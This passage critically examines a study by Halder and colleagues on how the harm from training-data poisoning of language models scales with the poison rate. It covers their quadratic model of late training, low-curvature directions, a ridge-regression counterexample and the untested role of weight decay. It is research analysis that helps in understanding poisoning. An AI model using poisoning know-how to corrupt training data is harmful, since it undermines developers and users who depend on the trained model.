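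Halder and colleagues mostly assume the connection between the regression and these models. They approximate the late stage of training by a quadratic problem, in which limited training time suppresses directions of low curvature, much as early stopping does in least squares. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support their assumption that many directions have very low curvature. They also assume that training lasted about as long as the theory requires for a fractional exponent to appear.

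A smooth problem can produce a similar pattern over a limited range of poison rates. In the one-feature ridge example with ℓ = 0.1, the harm near ε = 0.1 grows roughly like ε^1.5, although its formula contains only ε and ε² terms. Halder and colleagues consider such a linear term and argue that it cannot explain the exponents of their larger models. Runs at much lower poison rates would help distinguish the two explanations, since the smooth formula predicts an exponent close to 1 there. The experiments also do not show how regularization affects the exponent, because all runs used the same weight decay, a penalty similar to ridge.
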